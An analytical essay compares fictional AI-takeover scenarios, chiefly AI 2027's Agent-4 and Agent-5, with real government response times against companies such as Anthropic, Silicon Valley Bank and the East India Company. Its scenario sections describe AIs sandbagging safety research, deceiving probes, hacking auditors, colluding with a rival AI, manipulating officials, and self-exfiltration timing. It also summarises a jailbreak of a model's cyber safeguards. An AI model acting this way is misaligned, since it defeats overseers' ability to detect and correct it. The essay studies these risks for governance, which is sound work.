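Agent-4, the AI that turns against the company, arrives in September 2027. It is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies of it think about 50 times faster than people do. OpenBrain trained it to succeed at hard tasks but could check its honesty in only a few areas. Agent-4 wants to continue its research and gain influence, and it knows that OpenBrain wants something else. It has no reason to escape from the data centre, because OpenBrain will let it help design the next model, Agent-5. It plans to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4.

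OpenBrain finds two anomalies that month. When an older model adds random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some safety research, as if Agent-4 had been doing it badly on purpose. Probes that monitor Agent-4's internal activity also suggest it is thinking about deception and AI takeover when its tasks give it no reason to. The safety team wants to suspend Agent-4 and go back to the older model. Management hesitates because either finding could be a false alarm and a Chinese competitor, DeepCent, is only two months behind.

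In October, a whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and the White House sets up a committee of officials and company managers to oversee OpenBrain. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally in November, and by December Agent-5 is advising cabinet members and military leaders. According to *AI 2027*, December was probably the last month when people had any plausible chance of keeping control. The physical takeover is much slower. AI-run factories multiply through 2028, the American and Chinese AIs arrange a sham peace in 2029, and their joint successor kills almost everyone in mid-2030.

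Alex Kastner's October 2025 story for the AI Futures Project uses the same company and timeline, but the villain is OpenBrain's chief executive. In July 2027, he fears the government will push him aside. He has access to an unmonitored AI that never refuses a request, and in August he orders it to train a hidden loyalty to him into the company's models. To do this, the AI needs access to certain databases and some monitors and logs switched off. The chief executive has many of the permissions himself, and he gets the rest from a few submissive employees by claiming he is investigating spies.

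A government committee takes away the chief executive's special access later that year, but by then Agent-4 secretly works for him. In early 2028, the government gives OpenBrain the computers of rival American AI projects. A politician close to him wins that year's presidential election, and the chief executive gradually becomes the real ruler behind the new president.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, includes a story about an AI called Sable and its developer, Galvanic, which SuperSummary's study guide places in the near future. In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the point of no return is, "in a sense", when Galvanic carries on despite warning signs. They think it is too late once a superhumanly smart AI with alien preferences has escaped.

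The scenario is also deliberately slow. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* explains that Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible. The story could then have jumped from the opening of chapter 7 to the events of chapter 9, skipping most of the period in which outsiders might have noticed something.

The table separates what the authors state from what a reader has to infer.

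| Story | Hidden phase | First sign outside the company | Government response | Point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-4 at OpenBrain | About a month, from September 2027 (inferred) | Leaked memo, October 2027 (stated) | Joint committee votes in October to keep using the AI (stated) | End of December 2027 (stated as probable) |
| OpenBrain's chief executive | Five months or more, from August 2027 (inferred) | Competitors' suspicions, early 2028 (inferred) | Joint committee in late 2027, then rivals' computers go to OpenBrain in early 2028 (stated) | August 2027 (stated) |
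| Sable at Galvanic | Undated | None before the escape (inferred) | Too late after the escape (inferred) | Galvanic continues despite warning signs (stated) |

In the Agent-4 story, the government has about ten weeks between the leak and the end of December. AI 2027 says the AI progress it describes for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower. Scaling the ten weeks by the same factor would give the government between two weeks and almost a year. In the chief executive's story, he has essentially won months before anyone outside the company suspects him, so even an instant response to the first sign would come too late.

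Kastner borrowed the timeline from *AI 2027*, so the agreement between the two OpenBrain stories is not independent evidence. The timeline also depends on a very steep acceleration. In *AI 2027*, AI makes OpenBrain's progress on algorithms 1.5 times as fast in early 2026, three times as fast in January 2027 and about 50 times as fast by September. METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast in 2026 fits the early part of this curve fairly well, although METR measured overall progress rather than algorithms alone. The estimate can't be used to predict whether the speedup will next rise to three times or to fifty. According to a note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025, 2027 had been its authors' single most likely year for AGI, and their median estimates were somewhat later.

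### Why officials leave the AI running

In the Agent-4 story, the government fails because it decides to leave the AI running. The government reacts quickly, setting up the committee in the same month as the leak. It also seems able to shut the AI down, because officials and OpenBrain agreed in August to have an emergency shutdown system for data centres. Even in December, Agent-5 avoids an open coup because people could probably still shut it down.

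Part of the reason is that the evidence is ambiguous. The safety team had deliberately built some misaligned models and found that its methods could not reliably detect or remove the misalignment. This shows that Agent-4 could be scheming undetected, but not that it is. The sceptics on the committee can point out that the probes often raise false alarms, and argue that a monitored AI in a secure data centre can't do much harm. The memo gives officials a reason to act but no way to settle whether Agent-4 is scheming, and Agent-4 is doing the research that might settle it.

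The race with China matters even more. In September and October, opponents of a pause argue that DeepCent is only two months behind. In November, China's leader offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a treaty, and the American president turns him down because the United States is winning. Competition protects the AI here, though it is supposed to restrain a powerful company. If OpenBrain had been two years ahead, or if both countries had agreed to stop, the committee would have had much less to lose by suspending Agent-4.

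OpenBrain also has the president's support before anyone suspects its AI. Its American competitors call for regulation in July, but too late. The government's security measures make a warning less likely too. In May, OpenBrain sidelines or fires some employees who sympathise with AI safety, in case they become whistleblowers. The British government learns little, because its agreement to test models before deployment covers only those OpenBrain releases to outsiders. After the leak, the White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but gives up when employees protest.

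By December, many officials depend on Agent-5, the AI they would have to remove. It gives them excellent advice, and most people with access talk to it for hours a day. It also helps decide what evidence the committee sees. In the chief executive's story, the government lets suspicious competitors audit Agent-5, but Agent-5 controls the data centres it runs on, recognises the tests and can hack the auditors' equipment. The tests find nothing wrong, and officials dismiss the competitors as envious. An audit at that stage does some harm, because it gives officials a reason to ignore the next warning.

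One AI or company is also clearly ahead in all three stories. OpenBrain's American competitors are three to nine months behind in *AI 2027*, and OpenBrain keeps a lead of three to six months in Kastner's story. Kastner expects that it would be harder for a single group to act against the government if several teams stayed nearly level in the race. Yudkowsky and Soares give Sable no equal partly because they consider this realistic, according to their book's website.

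Cotra's worry that misaligned AIs might cooperate also comes true in the Agent-4 story. In early 2028, only DeepCent's AI really understands what Agent-5 is doing, and it makes a deal with Agent-5 instead of warning anybody.

The Agent-4 story depends on the committee's vote. If two of the six members who wanted to continue had voted to stop, the majority would have gone the other way. AI 2027 has a second ending that starts from the same point, in which OpenBrain slows down and people stay in control. AI 2027 presents the racing ending as the more plausible one, but that is a judgement about how ten imaginary people would vote. A reader who thinks officials would be more cautious can accept every technical assumption in the story and still expect the government to stop the takeover.

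### How much persuasion it takes

Agent-5 persuades officials through very skilled but ordinary lobbying and office politics, not hypnosis. *AI 2027* claims that the story would make sense even if Agent-5 were only as good as a typical corporate lobbyist. This is more plausible than it sounds, because Agent-5 mostly has to persuade officials to continue what they are already doing. They want to beat China, they have already decided that the AI is probably safe, and nothing bad has happened since.

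The chief executive needs much more than this, because his AI has to change who holds power. One reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's story doubted that slightly biased media and quiet sabotage of opponents could make him more than about ten times as likely to become dictator. That would raise a chance of one in a thousand, for example, to only about one in a hundred. The reader also doubted that TikTok could ever have put a much more pro-Chinese candidate into power, and thought that a larger shift would be obvious to the people losing.

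Kastner replied that Agent-5 would know what everyone involved wanted and could tailor its influence to each person. Another commenter acknowledged the research on nudging large groups of people but saw no evidence that the same methods could get a particular person to do a particular thing.

The first reader later realised that Agent-5 was supposed to be "wildly superhuman" at politics, and then put the plan's chance of success above 50%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how capable the AI was. The same reader thought there was more than a 10% chance that the United States would reject China's offer even without any manipulation. So a misaligned AI can manage with far less political skill if it only needs officials to continue what they are already doing than if it needs them to hand over power.

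Kastner gives the plotter permissions and obedient staff, which a misaligned AI would lack. Kastner also assumes that developers have learned to give AIs the goals they intend. The AI Futures Project team's guesses of the chance that a chief executive will use AI to become dictator range from 2% to 20%, but they apply only if no AI takes over.

A coup by the chief executive would still look almost the same from outside as one by an AI that used him and later turned on him. A government watching only for an ambitious executive might notice some of the same steps, such as a request to disable logging, without realising that the AI was behind them.

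Kastner thinks a concerned government could prevent hidden loyalties considerably more easily than misalignment. It could require companies to be more open and to have oversight that no employee can tamper with. These measures would directly address the chief executive's plan, because in August he needed people to bend the rules for him. They would help less against Agent-4, which became misaligned during normal training while employees were trying to make it safe.

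### Products, customers and regulators

The OpenBrain stories leave little time for a new technology to spread before the government has lost. An older scenario, in Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined*, relies more on the number of AI copies. The essay discusses a world in which human-level AI arrives around 2036. If training such an AI takes 10³⁰ computing operations and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second, the computing power used for training could run copies for a total of 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million copies for a year.

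It isn't obvious what 300 million new workers would do. A manager who suddenly received a million employees would have to define their jobs, decide who reports to whom and keep them from undoing one another's work. AI supervisors and years of practice with earlier systems could help, and some research divides easily into separate tasks. But a company that had never managed more than a few thousand people might waste much of its first few months.

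The company would then have to turn its research into products. A new machine usually goes through several prototypes, and its maker has to find suppliers for parts that may not exist yet. A medicine needs clinical trials and approval, which have often taken 10 to 15 years. Meanwhile, competitors would lobby hard for rules that held the company back. If they caught up within six months to two years, the company might lose its monopoly before it had sold much of what its AI invented. Investors could lend it money against future products, but they would want to inspect its plans.

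These delays would matter most for a company that had to become rich or build an army before it could resist the government. They would do much less to stop Agent-4, because OpenBrain loses control through internal research and advice to officials, neither of which requires a clinical trial. Even in *AI 2027*, new medicines move through the American regulator faster than ever before, but still very slowly by the AI's standards. By then it is 2028, and people have already lost their chance to regain control. The factories come later still, and the government speeds them up by waiving regulations in special economic zones.

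International competition could also shorten some of these delays. A government that feared losing to a foreign power might fund the AI, give it to the armed forces and house it in sites with their own power supply and missile defences. Features meant to protect the sites from enemies would also make the AI harder to shut down.

### War games

In a war game, players make the choices that a writer makes in a written scenario. This tests whether people who don't know the ending would act as the plot requires. The organisers still choose the roles, the starting situation, what each player knows and what the AI can do, so a game shows how people behave under those conditions.

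*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of Robot Insurgency, an exercise in a series on the "day after" AGI at the American research organisation RAND. Players simulated the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, where cabinet-level officials discuss a crisis before the president decides. They had to recommend how the US government should respond, and RAND wanted to learn how the country should prepare.

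The exercise begins after officials have gathered to discuss a crisis and ends before the president acts on their recommendation, so it covers only part of the time a government needs to decide. Players who accepted an invitation to an AGI exercise also have reason to suspect an AI from the start, while officials facing an unexplained cyberattack might not.

A captured company could be harder to recognise than an insurgency. In "AI 2027", the committee that votes on whether to keep using Agent-4 includes company managers, and the AI is still doing valuable work. A war game close to this situation would give players an ambiguous memo, a competitor two months behind and a company that insists it has fixed the problem. It would also need many groups of players, because a few could give a misleading result. If half of all groups would keep the AI running, four groups picked at random would all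 do so one time in sixteen.

*AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The exercises required specifying moves that discussions of AI takeover usually leave vague. Because the games helped shape the story, they can't also count as a separate check on it.

These war games also need a person to play or referee the superhuman AI. *AI 2027* compares guessing such an AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. A human will probably miss plans the AI would find, which makes the government's job too easy. An organiser can correct for this by ruling that the AI's persuasion or hacking succeeds, but then the organiser has decided much of what the game was meant to test.

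## How fast governments have acted against companies

Past interventions provide real response times, rather than ones invented by the organisers of a game. Governments have seized factories, closed banks and forced products off the market, and court papers and news reports often record the day or even the minute of each step. These cases show how fast a government can act against an ordinary company once it wants to, but it might take much longer to recognise that an AI has taken control of one.

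### The order against Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same AI model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of trusted organisations could use it. Three days later, Anthropic took both offline worldwide because of an order from the US government.

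The warning came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's researchers found prompts that got past Fable 5's safeguards, and the model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. The government found out on Thursday 11 June, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day.

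On Friday, the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the fault or withdraw the models. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Both models were offline by 10 pm. The order came about a day after Jassy's call, and the company carried it out in less than five hours.

The letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, required Anthropic to apply for a licence before providing either model to any other country or to a "foreign person" anywhere, as quoted in NewsTimes' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). American export rules also count giving a foreigner access inside the United States as an export, so the letter covered many customers in America and some of Anthropic's employees. The letter didn't order a shutdown, but Anthropic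 had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

Lutnick could act this quickly because he relied on existing powers. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it inform a company that particular exports need a licence because they might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department has fairly regularly sent "is-informed" letters to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that no other departments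 had reviewed the letter and that none had to (S&P Global, 2026).

The evidence for the order is disputed. Kessler said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call, and pointed to CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models. Anthropic said at the time that the letter gave no details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow weakness. In later tests, Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could reproduce the exploit. The company ran these tests itself, but if the results are right, the government acted on evidence that was much weaker than it seemed.

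The two sides also disagree about what happened before the letter arrived. White House adviser David Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix or withdraw the model and that he had refused, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an official told Fox Business that the company had claimed Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. A source close to Anthropic denied this and said its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

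The government probably took longer than a day to decide, because part of it already wanted export controls when Jassy called. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had also lost trust in Anthropic after it gave an earlier Mythos model to about 50 organisations not on a government-approved list. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China.

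The controls lasted 18 days. Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the department let a list of organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also agreed to tell the government about malicious activity and work with it on future releases, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

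Several lawyers doubted that the letter would have survived a challenge. One told Herrera and Nolan that it was on "very shaky legal ground". In a Reuters report carried by the Miami Herald, export specialists pointed out that customers use AI models remotely, and that the export rules do not control remote use. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, four members of the House, two from each party, asked whether the department had skipped an interagency and public-notice process. These objections did not delay the shutdown, because Anthropic complied before arguing against it.

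### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic was already in a longer dispute with the US government. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline on 24 February 2026. It had until 5 pm on 27 February to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its sensitive systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Anthropic's CEO,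 Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February.

At 3:47 pm the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though agencies such as the Pentagon would have six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

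Some agencies complied within hours. The General Services Administration, which buys products for other agencies, suspended Anthropic's models that day, and the government's personnel office blocked access to Claude. The Treasury had removed the models by the end of the following week. The Pentagon moved more slowly. Its formal letter, dated 3 March, reached Anthropic on 4 March. On 5 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks. An agency can block a website in an afternoon, but military contractors had built Claude into other products that people relied on.

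Anthropic went to court in California and Washington because the Pentagon had used two different laws. It petitioned the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, on 9 March (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). It did not yet have the full reasons for the Pentagon's decision, and told the court that it received the formal determination only on 19 March (Anthropic, 2026).

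The two courts reached different results:

- On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the government-wide ban and one of the designations. Her order, quoted by WFMD (2026), left the government free to take any lawful action that had been open to it on 27 February.
- On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation. MeriTalk quotes its reasoning, which weighed the financial harm to one company against judges managing military procurement during a war.
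- On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand.
- On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

The two laws define a supply-chain risk differently. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the law in the California case requires an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. The law in the Washington case covers any person who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority decided that this did not require a bad motive, so training Claude to refuse certain tasks was enough to meet the definition.

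On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case. Almost nine months after Trump's announcement, the companywide dispute was still unsettled, but the Pentagon could keep removing Claude.

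Meanwhile, parts of the government had started using more of Anthropic's technology. Lin's ruling cites news reports from around mid-April that the NSA and NASA had begun to deploy Mythos, and that the White House budget office was preparing rules to let other agencies use it. This may not have broken any order, because Lin had already blocked the government-wide ban and the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, still had months to remove the company's products. But installing a new product went against the purpose of the removal order. On 17 April, seven weeks after Trump's announcement, White House officials discussed with Amodei how they could work together on Mythos.

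### Steel mills and a bank

In April 1952, US President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in a day. He feared that a steelworkers' strike would interrupt weapons production during the Korean War. On 4 April, the union gave notice of a strike that would begin just after midnight on 9 April. On the evening of 8 April, Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over the mills.

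Sawyer appointed the companies' own presidents to run the mills for the government, so he didn't need soldiers or new managers. The presidents obeyed under protest while their companies' lawyers sued. A district judge ruled against the seizure on 30 April, but an appeals court suspended his order the same day, so the government kept the mills. On 2 June, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court decided by six votes to three that Truman had no power to take them, ending the seizure after 55 days.

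The closure of Silicon Valley Bank was almost as quick, and it lasted. Late on Wednesday 8 March 2023, the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion on a bond sale and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion on Thursday and were trying to withdraw about $100 billion more on Friday. California's banking regulator closed the bank on Friday morning and put the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) in charge as receiver. The government guaranteed all deposits on Sunday, and customers could use their money again on Monday.

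A receiver takes over the powers of a bank's directors and officers, along with its records and accounts. Federal law also largely prevents courts from interfering with the FDIC's work as receiver, while Truman had no comparable law to rely on.

But supervisors had known about some of the bank's problems for more than a year. The Federal Reserve's own review, published in April 2023, found that in November 2021, 16 months before the closure, its examiners had identified weaknesses in how the bank planned for sudden withdrawals. Their superiors did not force the bank to fix these weaknesses in time. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks.

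### Microsoft and Google

Antitrust cases are much slower because the government has to prove its case before a judge imposes a lasting remedy. The US Justice Department and 20 states sued Microsoft on 18 May 1998 for illegally protecting its monopoly in PC operating systems. In June 2000, a judge ordered the company to split in two, but the order did not take effect while Microsoft appealed. An appeals court threw it out a year later, though it agreed that Microsoft had broken the law. The government then agreed to a settlement that restricted Microsoft's conduct. A new judge largely approved it on 1 November 2002, almost four and a half years after the complaint.

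Google's case took even longer. The Justice Department and 11 states sued over its search business on 20 October 2020. Judge Amit Mehta found in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, and he announced the remedies on 2 September 2025. He banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors, but he refused to make it sell its Chrome browser. During the case, AI chatbots became an alternative to search engines, and Mehta took them into account. A company whose power doubled every few months would have changed far more in that time.

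Courts can act sooner when a government asks for a temporary order, but the company still has to carry it out. In October 1997, the Justice Department accused Microsoft of breaking an earlier settlement by making PC manufacturers take its web browser with Windows 95. Fifty-two days later, a judge ordered it to stop. Microsoft responded by offering manufacturers a choice between an outdated version of Windows and one that did not work. The two sides reached a compromise in January 1998, and an appeals court overturned the order that June.

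### The response times compared

| Case | Start of the clock | Time to the order | From order to effect | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Jassy's call, 11 June 2026 | About 1 day | Less than 5 hours | Government withdrew the controls after 18 days |
| Ban on Anthropic, civilian agencies | Hegseth's ultimatum, 24 February 2026 | 3 days | Hours to about a week at the agencies named above | Judge blocked the ban after 27 days |
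| Ban on Anthropic, Pentagon systems | Hegseth's ultimatum, 24 February 2026 | 3 days to the announcement | Up to 180 days after the removal order | Courts split over the two designations |
| Steel mills | Strike notice, 4 April 1952 | 4 days | Same day | Supreme Court reversed the seizure after 55 days |
| Silicon Valley Bank | Bank's announcement, 8 March 2023 | Less than 2 days | Immediate | Closure stood |
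| Microsoft | Complaint, 18 May 1998 | 2 years to the break-up order, almost 4½ years to the approved settlement | Break-up never took effect | Restrictions on conduct replaced the break-up |
| Google search | Complaint, 20 October 2020 | Almost 5 years to the remedies decision | In stages | Google appealed |

The short times depend heavily on which event they are measured from. Silicon Valley Bank's two days become 16 months if measured from the examiners' findings, and the Pentagon's three days become about five months if measured from the original disagreement. The antitrust times would also be longer if measured from the start of the government's investigations of the two companies rather than from its lawsuits.

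The table also leaves out every case in which officials received a warning and did nothing. If a government ignored nine warnings and acted within a day on the tenth, only the tenth would appear. The times therefore show how fast governments can act when they are determined to, and a typical response to an ambiguous warning about an AI could be much slower.

### What separates hours from years

A government can act within hours if the law already lets an official act without first persuading a judge. Lutnick could send a letter, and California's regulator could close a bank. The Justice Department had clear legal authority to sue Microsoft and Google, but under antitrust law it needed a trial to win the remedies it wanted.

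Truman's seizure shows that a leader can also act quickly without valid legal authority, although he couldn't keep the mills. For a government facing a captured company, a 55-day order might be enough if investigators used the time to find and remove the AI. It would be of little use if they spent those weeks waiting for the courts to decide whether they could investigate.

Governments can also act faster when there is only one decision-maker. Kessler's account suggests that Commerce avoided the review that several departments would have given an ordinary licence application. In the fictional *AI 2027*, by contrast, a committee of ten votes on whether to suspend a suspicious AI. A review by several departments would have been slower but probably more accurate, because more reviewers might have noticed that other models could do what Amazon had found Fable 5 doing. The government might then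 never have issued the order.

The fast orders also had clear targets. Anthropic knew which two models the letter covered, and the FDIC knew which bank to enter. In the Microsoft case, the company was known, but the parties argued for years about what it should have to change. A government that suspected an AI of steering a company might not know which model was responsible, which subsidiaries were involved or where copies of the model were.

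Agencies can carry out a decision faster when they have practice. The FDIC handled 465 bank failures between 2008 and 2012, so its staff knew how to secure the records, calculate what customers were owed and reopen branches. No agency has comparable experience of removing an AI from a working company. The Fable 5 order took effect quickly, without a procedure the government had rehearsed, because Anthropic knew how to switch off its own product.

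In every fast case, people at the company did most of what the government wanted. Anthropic's engineers disabled the models, and steel executives ran the seized mills. Microsoft's response to the 1997 order shows how much a company can frustrate a government while claiming to comply. A few companies have gone further and used force.

### If the company were captured

If a government could repeat the Fable 5 timetable against a captured company, a usable warning two days before entrenchment would be early enough, provided the order removed the AI. The Fable 5 order only restricted who could use it, by requiring a licence for foreign customers and employees. Nothing in the published wording prevented American staff from running the models inside Anthropic, so an AI whose power came from internal deployment could have kept working throughout the 18 days.

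The company also heard about Amazon's discovery before the government did. This is normal and usually sensible, since a developer needs to know about a fault to fix it. At a captured company, however, the AI might read the report first. If the AI's files took up one terabyte and it had a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, it could send a full copy elsewhere in about 13 minutes, or six copies within the 90-minute deadline, provided nobody blocked the transfer.

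Sawyer left the steel companies' presidents in charge because he wanted the mills to keep producing. Doing the same at a captured company would leave the deceived managers in place. A receiver could overrule them but would still have to learn how the business worked. If the receiver relied on the company's own software for this, the AI could influence what the receiver saw.

A captured company could also argue that it had fixed the problem. In June 2026, Anthropic examined Amazon's report, trained the new classifier and supplied much of the evidence that its safeguards worked. Government testers at CAISI tried the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extremely strong. That independent check would matter much more if a misaligned AI had produced the company's own tests. The testers would then have to look for a hidden goal, which is much harder than checking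 whether a known prompt still gets past the safeguards.

The courts probably wouldn't protect such a company from the first order. In the fast cases, judges intervened only after the government had acted, and the first lasting block came 27 days after Trump's announcement. If the AI were a week from entrenching itself, a lawsuit would come too late to save it from an effective shutdown. Courts would matter more if the government first tried a limited measure and then needed permission for a stronger one, or if a judge restored the company's access to its computers before investigators had finished. The company's lawyers could argue its case in good faith without knowing they were helping an AI.

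The split over Anthropic's designation also affects what a government would have to prove. The Pentagon argued partly that Claude was a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors, but Lin noted the government's concession that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other such models. Officials with a real but unproven suspicion about one company's AI could face the same objection. The D.C. Circuit's approach would make their task easier, because they would not have to show why a supplier had manipulated its product. Even so, that law only lets the government stop buying the product or bar its contractors from using it, and doesn't authorise anyone to switch off the company's computers.

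Trump's ban on government use of Anthropic's products took effect at some agencies within hours, but it didn't stop the company from growing. By June 2026, less than four months after he announced the ban, Anthropic had raised another $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Herrera and Nolan.

An obvious emergency might produce a faster and stronger response than any of these cases. Officials who saw an AI copying itself into a power company's computers would have better evidence than Lutnick had, and judges would have more reason to allow urgent action. If Congress passed new shutdown powers, they could remove some of the legal doubt. But a captured company that kept paying its bills and answering its regulators might look more like Silicon Valley Bank in November 2021, when regulators knew about the bank's weaknesses but no one was yet willing to close it.

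## Companies that defied or displaced a state

Anthropic, the steel companies and Microsoft complied with government orders, challenged them in court or evaded them. The English East India Company and Russia's Wagner Group had armies. In the eighteenth century, the East India Company took over Bengal, one of the richest places in the world. In June 2023, Wagner's fighters came within a few hours' drive of Moscow.

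### How the East India Company took Bengal

London merchants founded the East India Company in 1600 to trade with Asia. Bengal, then a province of India's Mughal Empire, made the cotton and silk they most wanted. The Company first tried to get better trading terms by force in a war from 1686 to 1689, but the Mughals nearly expelled it from the province.

The Company had more success with patience. In 1717, the emperor confirmed that it could export goods from Bengal duty-free in return for a small annual payment. *The Corporation That Changed the World* (Robins, 2012) describes how the Company stretched this privilege. Its president in Calcutta could issue passes that exempted goods from duty. He gave some to its staff for their private trade and sold others to local merchants, so the nawab, Bengal's ruler, lost the tax. The authorities in Bengal noticed and made the Company pay extra duty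 seven times between 1727 and 1749.

In the 1740s, the war between Britain and France spread to their trading companies in southern India. The fighting left the East India Company with experienced troops, a gifted commander named Robert Clive, and practice in backing one Indian prince against another. The Company had also fortified Calcutta. The nawab Alivardi Khan objected, "You are merchants, what need have you of a fortress?"

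His grandson Siraj-ud-Daula came to power in April 1756 and told the Company to demolish its fortifications and stop selling passes. When it refused, he captured Calcutta in June. Bengal's government had recognised the threat, decided what to do and done it within about two months, but it still lost. Clive arrived from Madras with Company soldiers and Royal Navy ships, retook Calcutta early in 1757 and joined a plot by Bengali bankers and a disgraced general, Mir Jafar. Siraj discovered it and tried to make peace with the plotters. At Plassey, on 23 June 1757, about 3,000 Company soldiers defeated his divided army of perhaps 50,000, and the Company made Mir Jafar nawab.

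Over the next eight years, the Company put four nawabs on the throne. One of them, Mir Kasim, abolished internal customs duties for everybody, which made the Company's exemption worthless. The Company went to war again and defeated him and his allies, including the emperor, at Buxar in 1764. In August 1765, the emperor granted the Company the *diwani*, the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. Clive expected a profit of £1.65 million a year.

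The Company won at Plassey only a year after it was expelled from Calcutta, but it had spent decades building up its trade, debts, friendships and fortifications in Bengal, mostly with official permission. It also faced a much weaker opponent than in the 1680s, because the Mughal Empire was falling apart.

### Why Parliament took so long

News of the Battle of Plassey took about eight months to reach London, and so did news of the *diwani*, the Company's right to tax Bengal. Parliament passed its first major law on how the Company governed its territory in 1773, almost eight years after the Company won that right, so the time news took to travel by ship accounts for less than a tenth of the delay.

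Distance was a bigger obstacle to enforcement. In 1766, the East India Company's directors in London learned that Clive and about 60 colleagues had given themselves a monopoly on salt, betel nut and tobacco in Bengal. The directors forbade it, but the council in Calcutta took until September 1768 to wind it up. Although the directors were legally in charge and knew about the monopoly, they could not stop it quickly.

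The Seven Years' War had left the British government almost bankrupt, and it responded to the *diwani* by demanding £400,000 a year from the Company. Any reform that reduced the Company's income would also put this payment at risk.

Many politicians had a stake in the Company too. Clive sat in Parliament, and other men bought seats with fortunes they had made in India. Edmund Burke, whose brother lost heavily when the Company's shares crashed in 1769, defended its privileges for several years before becoming one of its fiercest critics. Rival factions also feared that whoever controlled appointments in India could use them to dominate British politics, so leaving the appointments to the Company's directors seemed safer. According to Open's *The First Predator*, the Company also argued successfully that the *diwani* legally belonged to it and not to the Crown.

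The people the Company harmed had no vote in Britain. After the rains failed in 1769, famine killed at least 1.2 million and perhaps 10 million people in Bengal. Robins recounts how Company staff bought up rice and sold it at famine prices, while the Company raised its tax rate. Reports of the famine horrified many people in London. In March 1771, the shareholders voted themselves a dividend of 12.5%, the highest the government allowed.

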